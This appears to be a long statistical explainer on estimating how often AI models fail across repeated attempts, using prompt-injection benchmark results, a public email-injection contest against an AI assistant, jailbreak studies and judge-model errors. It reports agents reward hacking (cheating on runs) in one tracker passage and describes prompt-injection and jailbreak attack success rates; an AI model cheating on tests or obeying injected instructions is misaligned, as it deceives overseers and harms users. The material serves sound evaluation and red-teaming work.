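The formula overestimates the at-least-once rate in every row, and rounding doesn't explain the gap. Rounding matters most in the first row, where a published 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%. The formula then gives 2.2% to 3.7%, still above 2.0%. For GPT-5.6 Sol the range is 37.2% to 38.1%, well above 20.0%.

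Sol's expected number of successes in 15 attempts is 15 × 3.1%, or 0.465. Since only 20.0% of batches contain a success, those batches contain 2.3 successes on average. If every scenario had the same rate, that average would be 1.2. Sol's two figures would fit a distribution in which 78% of scenarios never break and 22% break on 14% of attempts, but many other distributions would fit them too.

The two browser rows differ widely in per-attempt rate but only slightly in at-least-once rate. About four times as many attacks succeeded against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5, but the number of scenarios with at least one success was similar, at 11 of 129 for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5. Within those scenarios, about 43% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and about 13% against Sonnet 5. Opus 5's failures were mostly repeats in the same few scenarios, while Sonnet 5's were spread over almost as many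 scenarios as they would be if every scenario had the same rate.

In the two rows for Opus 4.5, the gap widens with k, from under 5 points at ten attempts to 36 at a hundred. These numbers are useful only for that comparison, because Anthropic later found and corrected grading errors in the benchmark. Its Opus 4.6 card gives 16.5% for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts, counting only instructions hidden in third-party content.

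The rows are not directly comparable because the tests define attempts differently. In the current Gray Swan benchmark, an attempt is one of 1,130 attacks, about 40 for each of 28 scenarios, that the company and its partners selected because they worked on several models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the 15 attempts in Gray Swan's public results as 15 different attacks, so k = 15 doesn't mean sending one attack 15 times. If the 15 are picked at random from a scenario's attacks, the spread between those attacks doesn't affect the at-least-once rate, as with fresh random prompts, and the shortfall in the table reflects spread between scenarios. The benchmark's 0.2% rate for Opus 5 is also for these selected attacks, and attacks not selected for past success would probably succeed less often.

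The attackers in the coding and graphical-interface tests adapt. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic compares an attacker that gets one attempt with one that gets 200 attempts to refine its attack. If each attempt built on the last, the at-least-once rate could be higher than the formula predicts, but the published rate is lower. Trying variations on a failed idea would lower the rate, as would spread between scenarios, and the published figures can't separate the two effects. Spread must be part of the explanation for Opus 4.6, though, because 78.6% is 11 of 14 scenarios. In the other three, all 200 attempts failed, which would be practically impossible if each attempt had a 17.8% chance of success.

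Anthropic changed its browser test between the two cards. For Opus 4.6, it used 389 scenarios with ten attempts each and counted an attempt only if the model viewed the injected text. For Opus 5, it used 129 scenarios, selected so that the model always views the attack. A difference between the two cards' browser results could therefore come from the model, the test, or both.

A published at-least-once rate is also easy to misread. VentureBeat wrote of Opus 4.6 that "by the 200th attempt, the breach rate hits 78.6%". The figure is the share of the 14 scenarios that had broken at least once by then, though the wording could suggest that the 200th attempt itself succeeds 78.6% of the time. It is also a poor guide to any particular scenario, since each one either broke or didn't.

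The comparison between two models also depends on k. Anthropic's card describes GPT-5.6 Sol as ten times as likely to be successfully attacked as Opus 5, which is correct at 15 attempts. At one attempt, the published rates are 3.1% and 0.2%, a ratio of about 15 (12 to 21, allowing for rounding). The card notes that the tests of other companies' models used public services that may include additional safeguards, so the ratio doesn't compare the models alone.

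### Reading a figure for a single k

Many published figures come with only one value of k, which leaves the rate at other values uncertain within the two limits from Jensen's inequality. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported one score per test for GPT-6 Sol in October 2026: 99.99% robustness to direct injections and 97.13% to indirect ones, where the malicious instruction sits in outside content. If 97.13% is the share of single attempts that the model resisted, one attempt succeeds 2.87% of the time. The chance that at least one of fifteen attempts at the same scenario succeeds would then be between 2.87%, the same as for one attempt, and 35.4%, about twelve times as high.

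The at-least-once rate also limits the average rate. In the results that iAfrica reported from Gray Swan's tracker, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. The average rate per attack is therefore between 0.16%, if all scenarios are equally vulnerable, and 2.3%, if a few scenarios break every time and the others never do. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which attackers compromised 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the range is 17% to 94.3%.

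Anthropic is the developer that most clearly reports several values of k. It gives results at 1, 10 and 15 attempts on the current Gray Swan benchmark, and both per-attempt and per-scenario results for its coding, computer-use and browser tests. It used 1, 10 and 100 attempts on the older benchmark, which it retired because its models were scoring near the maximum, so the 100-attempt series has no direct successor. OpenAI reported single scores for GPT-6 Sol in October, continuing the practice that VentureBeat found in June.

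Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers models from many developers but uses different measures for different benchmarks. For safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, it gives the chance of a break within one attempt, while the injection figures iAfrica reports from the tracker are for 15 attempts. For reward hacking, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its report on Google's Gemini 4 Neon lists per-attempt rates of 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse, and a per-run rate of 8.0% for reward hacking. iAfrica also reports that the chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure in the tracker's tests, which a one-attempt figure can't show.

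Developers would help readers most by publishing the number of hits for each prompt. From those counts a reader could calculate the mean, the spread and the at-least-once rate for any k up to the number of samples. Anthropic's tables come close in one case, the Opus 5 computer-use test, where every success fell in a single scenario, so a reader can calculate that scenario's 7.5% rate from the totals.

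## Estimating the at-least-once rate from a finite number of samples

Even if a developer publishes the number of hits for each prompt, readers still have to estimate the rate from that count. A prompt that gives one hit in ten samples may have a per-sample rate p of 10%. But a prompt with a rate of 3% would also give exactly one hit 23% of the time, and a prompt with a rate of 30% would do so 12% of the time. Estimating 1 − (1−p)^k from c hits in n samples requires a rule, or estimator, and different estimators give different answers from the same count.

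### Three estimators for one prompt

The simplest method is to draw exactly k samples and estimate the at-least-once rate as 100% if any of them is a hit and 0% if none is. This estimate is unbiased, because the probability that a batch of k samples contains a hit is the at-least-once rate itself. It is also very noisy. If p is 10% and k is 5, the true rate is 41.0%, and every estimate is off by either 41 or 59 percentage points.

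For one prompt, the plug-in estimate of the at-least-once-in-k rate is 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, where c/n is the observed share of hits. With one hit in ten samples and k = 5, it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41.0%.

The subset estimator, which Chen and colleagues used for Codex, is the share of all groups of k among the n samples that contain at least one hit:

1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

Ten samples contain 252 different groups of five. If exactly one sample shows the behavior, 126 of those groups include it, so the estimated at-least-once-in-five rate is 50%.

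The plug-in and subset estimates differ because the plug-in estimate allows the same result to be drawn more than once. The subset estimate is the chance of finding the one hit when drawing five different results from the ten, which is one half. The plug-in estimate is the chance of finding it when each result goes back before the next draw, so the same miss can come up several times. Five real samples are five separate outputs, so drawing an old result again is not equivalent to taking a new sample.

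### Why the subset estimator is unbiased

The samples are independent, so any particular group of k, such as the first k, has no hits with probability (1−p)^k. There are C(n,k) such groups, so the expected number without a hit is C(n,k) × (1−p)^k. Expected values add even when the groups are dependent, as they are here because they overlap.

A group of k samples has no hit only if all k come from the n−c misses, so there are C(n−c,k) such groups. Each of the C(n,k) possible groups has no hit with probability (1−p)^k, so the expected value of C(n−c,k) is C(n,k) × (1−p)^k. The estimator 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k) therefore has an expected value of exactly 1 − (1−p)^k. Tironi and colleagues give this proof. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) reaches the same result by treating the estimator as an average over all groups of k samples, where a group counts as 1 if it contains a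 hit and 0 otherwise.

Computing the two binomial coefficients separately is a bad idea. With n = 200 and k = 100, the values Chen and colleagues used for their largest k, C(n,k) has 59 digits. With n = 2,000 and k = 1,000 it has 601, too many for the standard number format on most computers. Chen and colleagues published a script that avoids the problem by cancelling common factors and multiplying the remaining terms one at a time. One such form has c factors:

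1 − (1 − k/n) × (1 − k/(n−1)) × … × (1 − k/(n−c+1))

When k cards are drawn from n, the chance that the first hit is not among them is 1 − k/n. If it isn't, the chance that the second hit isn't either is 1 − k/(n−1), and so on. With two hits in ten samples and k = 5, the chance of drawing no hits is 1/2 × 4/9, or 22.2%, so the estimate is 77.8%. If there are fewer than k misses, every group of k samples contains a hit and the estimate is 100%.

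The same counting gives an unbiased estimate of the all-k rate, C(c,k)/C(n,k), which is the share of groups that contain only hits. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, the unbiased estimate of its chance of five successes in a row is 50%, while the plug-in estimate is 0.9^5, or 59.0%.

### The bias of the plug-in estimate

The table shows every possible result from ten samples when the true per-sample rate is 10% and the tester wants to estimate the at-least-once rate for k = 5. The true at-least-once rate is 41.0%.

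| Hits in 10 samples | How often this happens | Plug-in estimate | Subset estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 38.7% | 41.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 83.2% | 91.7% |
| 4 or more | 1.3% | 92.2% or more | 97.6% or more |
| Average, weighted by frequency | | 34.9% | 41.0% |

The plug-in estimate is right when the tester sees one hit, because the observed share then equals the true rate. On average, though, it is six points too low. It is 41 points too low when there are no hits and only 26 points too high when there are two. This is again due to Jensen's inequality, since the curve 1 − (1−p)^k flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the estimate less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

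The formula gives too high a result when applied to the average rate over many prompts, because the average hides the spread between prompts. Applying it to each prompt's measured share and then averaging gives too low a result, because chance adds spread to the shares. Using the subset estimator on each prompt and then averaging avoids both errors.

The plug-in bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. With 100 samples instead of ten, the average in this example is only 0.65 points too low. The bias remains large when k is close to n and hits are rare. If a behavior has a per-sample rate of 0.1%, testers who each draw 1,000 samples and use the plug-in estimate for k = 1,000 would report 46.9% on average, while the true figure is 63.2%. The bias is also in the more dangerous direction for safety work, because it understates the chance of a harmful output and overstates the chance that an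 agent will succeed every time.

For a single prompt, though, the plug-in estimate is often closer to the true rate than the subset estimate. In the table's example, its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 29.2 points, compared with 32.7 for the subset estimator, because plug-in estimates vary less. This advantage disappears when the tester averages over many prompts. With 100 prompts like this one, chance errors mostly cancel and the subset estimator's typical error falls to 3.3 points, but the plug-in estimate keeps its bias of 6.1 points however many prompts there are.

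A bias of this size can change the outcome of a comparison. In *Pdb or Not to Be*, Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026) ran two kinds of coding agent three times each on 500 software-repair tasks. One agent looked for bugs with shell commands and the other with an interactive debugger, to test whether one run of each agent solves more tasks than two runs of the shell agent. With the Nemotron-3-Ultra model, two shell runs solved 62.7% of tasks at least once, and one run of each agent solved 60.3%. Both figures are unbiased estimates.

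If Magnuson and colleagues had used the plug-in estimate for the two shell runs, the figure would have been 2.0 points lower, at 60.7%, and that lead would have fallen from 2.4 points to 0.4. With three runs and k = 2, the plug-in estimate is 11.1 percentage points lower than the subset estimate on every task with one or two successes, and equal to it on all others. At least one of the three shell runs solved 65.4% of the tasks and all three solved 47.4%, so 18.0% had mixed results, which lowers the average by 2.0 points. The mixed pair's estimate doesn't have this bias because its two failure rates come from separate sets of runs, and the product of independent unbiased estimates is unbiased.

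### Why n must be at least k

The subset estimator needs at least k samples because it uses groups of k. With fewer samples, no other formula can give the right answer on average for every per-sample rate p. Suppose a tester has one sample and wants the at-least-once rate for k = 2. Any formula gives some estimate a after a miss and some estimate b after a hit, so its average estimate is a(1−p) + bp. This is a straight line in p, while the true rate, 2p − p², is a curve. The line can match the curve at no more than two values of p, and the tester doesn't know p.

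With n samples, the average of any rule is a sum of terms in p^c × (1−p)^(n−c), which is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. The true rate, 1 − (1−p)^k, is a polynomial of degree k. Two polynomials that agree for every p between 0 and 1 must be identical, so no rule is unbiased when k is greater than n. Andrey Kolmogorov proved more generally in 1950 that a function of p has an unbiased estimate from n yes-or-no samples if and only if it is a polynomial of degree n or less. Walder and Karkhanis applied this result to pass@k.

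The formula can give impossible probabilities when k exceeds the number of samples, n. With one hit in ten samples, the product form reduces to k/n, which at k = 20 would be a probability of 200%. Tironi and colleagues point out that the benchmark estimate is undefined if even one prompt has fewer than k samples. If crashes leave one task with eight of its ten planned runs, the largest usable k for the whole set is eight, unless the tester reruns the task or drops it.

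To estimate the at-least-once rate for k above n, a tester must accept some bias or assume something about the rates, such as the shape of their distribution over prompts. The theorem applies only to single best estimates, not to intervals. If the samples are independent, a range of plausible values for p gives a range for the at-least-once rate at any k.

### Unbiased estimates can be very imprecise

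The product form shows how little can be learned from a single hit. With c = 1, only one factor remains, so the subset estimate is exactly k/n. One hit in 1,000 samples gives 10% at k = 100, 50% at k = 500 and 100% at k = 1,000. At k = n, the only group is the whole batch, so the estimate is either 0% or 100%, the same as a direct check. With no hits, the estimate is 0% at every k.

The variance of the subset estimator has an exact formula, which Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derived in November 2026. They note that two other recent manuscripts contain related results and that the formula is a special case of a theory that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948. For one prompt:

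variance = sum over r from 1 to k of [C(k,r) × C(n−k,k−r) / C(n,k)] × [(1−p)^(2k−r) − (1−p)^(2k)]

The fraction in the first bracket is the chance that two groups of k, picked at random from the n samples, share exactly r samples. Together the two groups contain 2k − r different samples, so the probability that neither has a hit is (1−p)^(2k−r). If they shared no samples, it would be (1−p)^(2k). The second bracket is the difference between these probabilities, which measures how much the shared samples make the groups agree. When n is much larger than k, most pairs of groups share few samples or none, so averaging over the groups removes most of the noise.

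For p = 10% and k = 5, the formula gives the subset estimator a standard deviation of 49.2 percentage points at n = 5, 32.7 at n = 10 and 9.9 at n = 100. At n = 5, the estimator only checks whether any of the five samples shows the behavior. For large n, Walder and Karkhanis approximate the variance more simply as k² × p × (1−p)^(2k−1) / n.

Testers often set n to a multiple of k. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on language models that fill in a text over several passes, recommends between two and four times k. Its worst-case 95% margins of error for a set of 974 programming problems are 1.4 and 2.0 points, depending on the setting. That many samples is enough for an average over a large benchmark where models often succeed, but not for one prompt and a rare behavior. If p is 0.1% and k is 100, the true at-least-once rate is 9.5%. With n = 400, a tester sees no hits 67%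 of the time and reports 0%. The next possible estimate is 25%, from a single hit, so no result can be close to the true rate.

For rare behaviors, precision depends on the number of hits, not on the ratio of n to k. When kp is small, the estimate's standard deviation is about the true rate divided by the square root of the expected number of hits. Reducing it to about 10% of the true rate takes about 100 hits, which for a 0.1% behavior means about 100,000 samples.

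### An interval for the at-least-once rate

The true p in the variance formula is unknown, so testers substitute c/n to get a standard error. For one hit in 1,000 samples and k = 100, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the 10% estimate then runs from −8% to 28%, although a rate can't be negative.

It is better to find the interval for p first and then convert it. For one hit in 1,000 samples, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.0025%, the rate at which a tester would see one or more hits only 2.5% of the time, to 0.56%, the rate at which a tester would see one or none only 2.5% of the time. Because the at-least-once rate always rises with p, the ends of the interval can go straight into the formula, which gives about 0.25% and 43% at k = 100. An estimate of 10% for this at-least-once rate would be unbiased, but the data are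 compatible with figures 40 times lower or four times higher.

At k = 1,000 the interval runs from 2.5% to 99.6%, so it excludes the subset estimate of 100%. If the tester instead finds ten hits in 10,000 samples, the observed share is still 0.1%, but the interval at k = 100 narrows to between 4.7% and 16.8%. All these intervals assume that the judge labeled the hits correctly. If the judge may have been wrong about the only hit, the lower end should be zero.

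### No hits

When a test finds no hits, the plug-in estimate, the subset estimate and the standard error are all zero, but Milletarì and Kundu warn that this doesn't mean the true rate is zero. Setting the chance of no hits in n samples, (1−p)^n, to 5% and solving for p still gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above this limit, a test would find no hits less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call the 3/n approximation the rule of three.

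A public test that Fernando Irarrázaval ran in 2026 illustrates the rule. He gave an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 an email address and a file of secrets, then invited strangers to try to make it reveal the secrets. Willison (2026), a software and AI blogger, reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and none succeeded.

If none of 6,000 attempts produces a leak, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/6,000, or 0.05%, on the leak rate per attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak would be about 0.5% in ten similar attempts and 99% in 10,000. The true rate could also be zero, since a model that never leaks would produce the same record. The test therefore shows that a leak within ten attempts is unlikely, but it barely narrows the chance of one within 10,000.

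The upper limit on the at-least-once rate for k future attempts after n clean samples is 1 − 0.05^(k/n), so it depends only on the ratio of k to n. The limit is 95% when k equals n, 26% when k is a tenth of n, and 3% when k is a hundredth of n. To bring the limit down to 5%, a tester needs about 58.4 clean samples for every future attempt, or about 584,000 for 10,000 attempts.

### What "similar attempts" assumes

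The calculation treats the 6,000 emails as independent draws from the same population as the future attempts. Attempts can differ in their chance of success, as fresh random prompts do, without invalidating the calculation, but the mix of attempts may change. Willison wouldn't use the result to justify a system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where these attempts failed.

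The contest's rules also narrowed the mix. According to its website, hackmyclaw (2026), email was the only permitted route, automated mass-sending could get a sender banned, and the prize reached $1,000. Someone with more at stake or another way into the assistant belongs to a different population, so the contestants' 6,000 failures don't bound that person's success rate.

The true n may also be smaller than 6,000. Irarrázaval (2026) reports in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that the first 4,000 emails came from 1,600 senders, and that one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. After a few hundred attacks, the assistant began to skip emails that looked similar to earlier ones, and he had to restart it several times. If it properly processed only half of the 6,000, n is 3,000 and the upper limit on p doubles to 0.1%.

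The emails weren't independent samples from a fixed assistant either. Around the 500th email, the assistant wrote a note in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. Later emails reached an assistant that already had reason to be suspicious, unlike one that receives a single malicious email among ordinary messages. Irarrázaval also writes that most attempts were single messages, and he expects an attacker who patiently exchanges 20 emails to be more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. No formula can correct for that difference, because the test hardly sampled such conversations.

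### Intervals over many prompts

With many prompts, the tester applies the subset estimator to each one and averages the results. The error bar is harder to calculate because it depends on whether the result is meant to describe only these prompts or the wider population they came from.

If J prompts are a random selection from a population and the tester draws n samples from each, the variance of the average per-sample rate has two parts:

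variance = (variance of the per-prompt rates)/J + (average of p_i(1−p_i))/(nJ)

More samples per prompt reduce only the second part. The first part remains even if the tester knows every per-prompt rate exactly, because a different selection of prompts would have given a different average. If the tester wants the average only for a fixed list of prompts, the first part is zero.

Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with simulated data for 20 tasks, each run 20 times, with true pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average pass rate was 48.25%. Its standard error is 7.3 points as an estimate for a wider population of tasks and 2.0 points as an estimate for these 20 tasks alone. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gives 2.5 points, which is wrong for both purposes. This pooled standard error also keeps shrinking as the tester adds runs, even though there are still only 20 tasks.

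The same reasoning applies to the at-least-once rate, with each prompt's subset estimate in place of its share of hits. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) does this for pass@k by computing one estimate per task, averaging the estimates, and taking the standard error from the variation between them. This standard error also includes the noise within tasks, because noise in each task's estimate adds to the variation between estimates.

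A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the average without a formula. The tester draws J prompts from the list at random, with replacement, so some prompts can appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn prompt keeps all its samples. The tester recalculates the average, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling individual outputs instead can give a far narrower range. In the computer-use test of Opus 5 with extended thinking, all the successes came from one of the 14 scenarios. Resampling the 2,800 attempts as if they were unrelated gives a per-attempt rate of about 0.3% to 0.8%. Resampling the 14 scenarios gives 0% to 1.6%, because about a third of the resampled sets leave out the scenario with the successes and some include it three times.

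The lower end of 0% can't be right, because the population contains at least one weak scenario. This error shows that a bootstrap on 14 prompts is unreliable. For the at-least-once rate at 200 attempts, we can instead use the exact binomial interval for one broken scenario in 14, which is 0.2% to 34%. This interval still assumes the scenarios were selected at random, but the developer chose them. More attempts won't correct a set of prompts that is unlike the situations people care about.

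Resampling both prompts and the outputs within each prompt causes a subtler error. If a prompt has one hit in ten samples, its resampled batches average one hit, but some have none and others have two or more. At k = 5, the subset estimate is 50% for the original samples but averages 41.0% over the resampled batches. That average equals the plug-in estimate, so resampling outputs brings back the bias that the subset estimator removed.

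When testers compare two models on the same prompts, they should calculate both models' figures on the same resampled prompts. Otherwise, one model may look worse only because its resample contained more hard prompts. The result can also depend on k. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks, and its average pass rate rose in each of five areas, by 3.9 to 14.5 points. But at k = 5 and k = 20, the 95% intervals for the difference included zero. They conclude that the training mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

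### What counts as n

All of these calculations fail if n is not the number of samples. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations of coding agents that use the number of unit tests as n and the number of tests passed as c. But the unit tests all check the same program, so one run of an agent is one sample, however many tests there are.

In their example, two agents each submit one program. One program passes four of its ten tests and the other passes two of its five, so both have a pass rate of 40%. At k = 5, the misused formula gives 97.6% for the first agent and 100% for the second, because any draw of five from the second agent's five tests includes the two that passed. Neither agent has solved its task, and one run each is too few for an unbiased estimate of pass@5.

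In simulated data with three agents, ten tasks and eight runs per task, the misused formula gave an average pass@5 of 96.6%, while counting runs instead of tests gave 4.2%. The size of this gap depends partly on the simulation's settings, which counted a run as successful only if it passed at least 95% of its tests. Jiang and colleagues describe the error as current practice, but a simulation can't show how often evaluators make it. They also tried five real software-repair tasks with one run each. The agent passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests for a task but fully solved only one of the five tasks.

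Safety tests can go wrong in the same way. If three judge models all flag one output, that is only one hit from one sample. If an agent takes 500 harmless actions in one run, n is still 1 for estimating the rate per run, and the rule of three needs a much larger n to give a useful upper limit on that rate.

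## Judge errors and whether a single occurrence should count

The estimators in the previous section count every flagged sample as harmful, but judges make mistakes. A false positive is a harmless sample that the judge flags, and a false negative is a harmful sample that it passes. If a small share of samples are false positives, they add little to the per-sample rate but can account for most of the at-least-once rate.

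Suppose a model never shows the behavior, but the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of its samples. The measured per-sample rate is then 0.1%. The chance of at least one flag in 1,000 samples from a prompt is 63.2%, the same as for a real 0.1% behavior, so a tester with 100 prompts would report that about 63 of them produce the behavior. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives a similar example with fewer samples, in which a judge that errs on 1% of harmless answers flags at least one of 50 answers for 39.5% of requests.

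Suppose five of the 100 prompts show the behavior in 1% of samples and the other 95 never do. The true at-least-once rate at k = 1,000 is 5%, but the same judge would report about 65%. The judge's errors would raise the average per-sample rate only from 0.05% to 0.15%, which is still triple the true rate.

The 63% figure assumes that the judge errs equally often on every prompt. If all its errors fell on one prompt in a hundred, where it flagged 10% of harmless samples, its average false-positive rate would still be 0.1%, but it would flag only 1% of harmless prompts at least once. As with a model's behavior, the share of prompts flagged depends on how the errors are spread across prompts as well as on their average rate.

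### From the true rate to the observed rate

Let p be the true per-sample rate, f the share of harmless samples that the judge flags, and m the share of harmful samples that it misses. The judge flags a sample either because the sample is harmful and the judge catches it, which has probability p(1−m), or because the sample is harmless and the judge errs, which has probability (1−p)f. So:

observed per-sample rate = p(1−m) + (1−p)f

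If a behavior's true rate is p = 0.1%, and the judge has a false positive rate of f = 0.1% and a miss rate of m = 20%, the judge flags 0.18% of samples, and more than half of those are harmless. If these rates hold for every sample from one prompt, the chance of at least one flag in k = 1,000 samples is 83.5%, while the chance that the behavior occurs at least once is 63.2%.

False negatives usually distort the at-least-once rate less, because when a prompt elicits the behavior often, the judge can miss many occurrences and still flag one. If a prompt's true rate is 1% and the judge misses half of all occurrences, the observed per-sample rate falls to 0.5%, but the judge still has a 99.3% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 samples.

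Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use the same equation to show that a judge can make two equally safe models look different. In their example, each model truly fails half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each model's outputs correctly. But the judge's labels give an average attack success rate of 46% for one model and 60% for the other. Those figures fit a judge that catches 76% of the first model's harmful outputs and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second model. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack method.

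### Correcting the rate with a formula

Solving the equation for p gives a corrected rate:

p = (observed rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to correct the measured prevalence of a condition for errors in the test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models and estimates f and m from a calibration set of outputs whose true labels are known. The formula works only if the judge flags harmful samples more often than harmless ones, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states.

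*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the correction indiscriminately, because its variance grows with 1/(1−m−f)². If a judge gets 40% of both harmful and harmless samples wrong, 1−m−f is 0.2, which makes the standard error five times as large.

For rare behaviors, the uncertainty in f is usually the bigger problem. Suppose the calibration set contains 1,000 harmless samples and the judge wrongly flags one. The estimate of f is 0.1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%. If the observed rate is 0.18% and m is 20%, the corrected rate is 0.1%. Using the lower end of the interval for f gives 0.22%, and using the upper end gives a negative rate, so the calibration set is too small to show whether the model has the behavior.

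Applying the correction directly to an at-least-once rate requires the error rates of the whole procedure of drawing k samples and looking for a flag. In the example with 100 prompts, that procedure's false-positive rate at k = 1,000 is 63.2%, and correcting the observed 65% with it gives the true 5%. But the observed rate varies by about 5 points by chance, and the correction increases this to 13 points, which is too much to estimate a 5% rate usefully.

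A better judge would solve the problem, but showing that a judge is good enough takes many samples. To flag no more than 5% of harmless prompts when each is sampled 1,000 times, a judge can wrongly flag only about one harmless sample in 19,500. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 58,400 harmless samples with no false positives to be 95% confident that the judge meets that limit.

### Checking the hits

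One person can often read all the flagged samples. A test with 50 prompts and 1,000 samples each produces 50,000 outputs, but at an observed rate of 0.18%, the judge flags only about 90 of them. If the question is whether a prompt ever shows the behavior, the reviewer can move on from that prompt after confirming one hit. Estimating the per-sample rate, or the at-least-once rate for a smaller k, requires the number of real hits, so the reviewer has to read all the flagged samples or a random selection of them.

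Reviewing hits does not find false negatives, so someone also has to read a random selection of the outputs that the judge passed. This is hard for rare behaviors. Even if a reader finds nothing in 1,000 passed outputs, the behavior could still occur in 0.3% of all passed outputs, three times the true rate in the example.

Requiring a second judge model to agree can reduce false flags. If two judges each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless samples and their errors are independent, both flag a given harmless sample one time in a million, so only about 0.1% of harmless prompts have a sample flagged by both within 1,000 samples. But if each judge catches 80% of harmful samples, again independently, both catch only 64% of them.

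Judges' errors are probably not independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) collected human labels for 6,642 outputs that one judge model had flagged as harmful. The outputs came from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. The percentages printed beside those counts are reversed, but the paper also reports that the lowest harm scores were the most common, which supports the counts. A strict standard doesn't explain the low rate, since the labelers counted partial compliance as harmful even when the instructions wouldn't have worked.

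Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judge models on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, and found them only slightly better than a coin flip on average. The subset contained only outputs that another judge had already flagged, so it left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The result therefore exaggerates how bad the judges are on ordinary outputs, but it is still the relevant test for a second judge used to check the first one's hits. For several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a hit is real.

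One way to correct attack success rates for judge errors is to multiply the share of requests with a flagged output by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are really harmful. In one comparison, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. The correction lowers the rate too much when a request has several flagged outputs, since only one of them needs to be harmful. If each of five flagged outputs has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 70%.

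They therefore advise testers to collect several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. This helps only if someone reads the outputs, because a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of samples will produce about five flags in 5,000 samples even on a prompt that never elicits the behavior.

### One hundred answers and four verdicts

The 100-answer experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much the choice of judge matters. The researchers tested Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 50 harmful requests in their original wording, using their software's default temperature of 0.8. In the main part of the study, they judged a single answer to each request.

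| Judge | Requests with a hit, 1 answer | Requests with a hit, 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Model judge (Qwen3-30B) | 0% | 50% |
| Informal human review | not reported | about 42% |

The model judge rated whether an answer was a refusal, and how specific and convincing it was. The classifier judged only one of the 100 answers, selected by a separate scoring model, so its 80% rate may be lower than its at-least-once rate over all 100.

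Even a low error rate could produce the keyword rule's jump from 0% to 100%. If 4% of the answers to each request contained none of the listed refusal expressions, the rule would find no hits 13% of the time with one answer to each of 50 requests, and it would flag all 50 requests 43% of the time with 100 answers to each.

The human review was one author's subjective judgment, and nobody had validated the model judge for this task. But the review largely agreed with the model judge on the answers the judge had flagged, which suggests that many of its hits were real. So a model that refused all 50 requests when asked each one once probably gave harmful answers to around 20 of them when asked 100 times. The researchers ran the experiment only once, on one small, old model, so the 42% is weak evidence about current systems.

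The paper recommends that safety assessments report cumulative failure, meaning the probability of at least one validated failure as the number of attempts increases. A test that counts refusals to single requests would have missed everything in the right-hand column. The paper also recommends testing unmodified requests with as many attempts as the attack gets, so that readers can separate the effect of the attack from the effect of asking again. Validating the failures is essential, because a cumulative curve based on the keyword rule would have mostly measured the judge's errors.

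### Judging one answer ten times

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, Qualcomm, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its metric, Consistency for Attack Success, counts an attack as successful only if all k verdicts are "harmful", so success becomes harder as k grows. The paper tested four attack methods against five open-weight models, with two judge models from Meta. When k rose from 1 to 10, the success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 configurations. For one method it fell from 96% to 80%.

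When the judge ran at temperature 0, the success rate did not fall. The tested model was presumably still running at the study's standard temperature of 0.5, so fresh answers would have varied, and even a perfectly consistent judge would have flagged some and passed others. The constant rate therefore indicates that the judge was assessing one stored answer repeatedly. If so, the fall of 12 to 24 points measures how often the judge changes its verdict on the same answer, not whether the model would give a harmful answer again.

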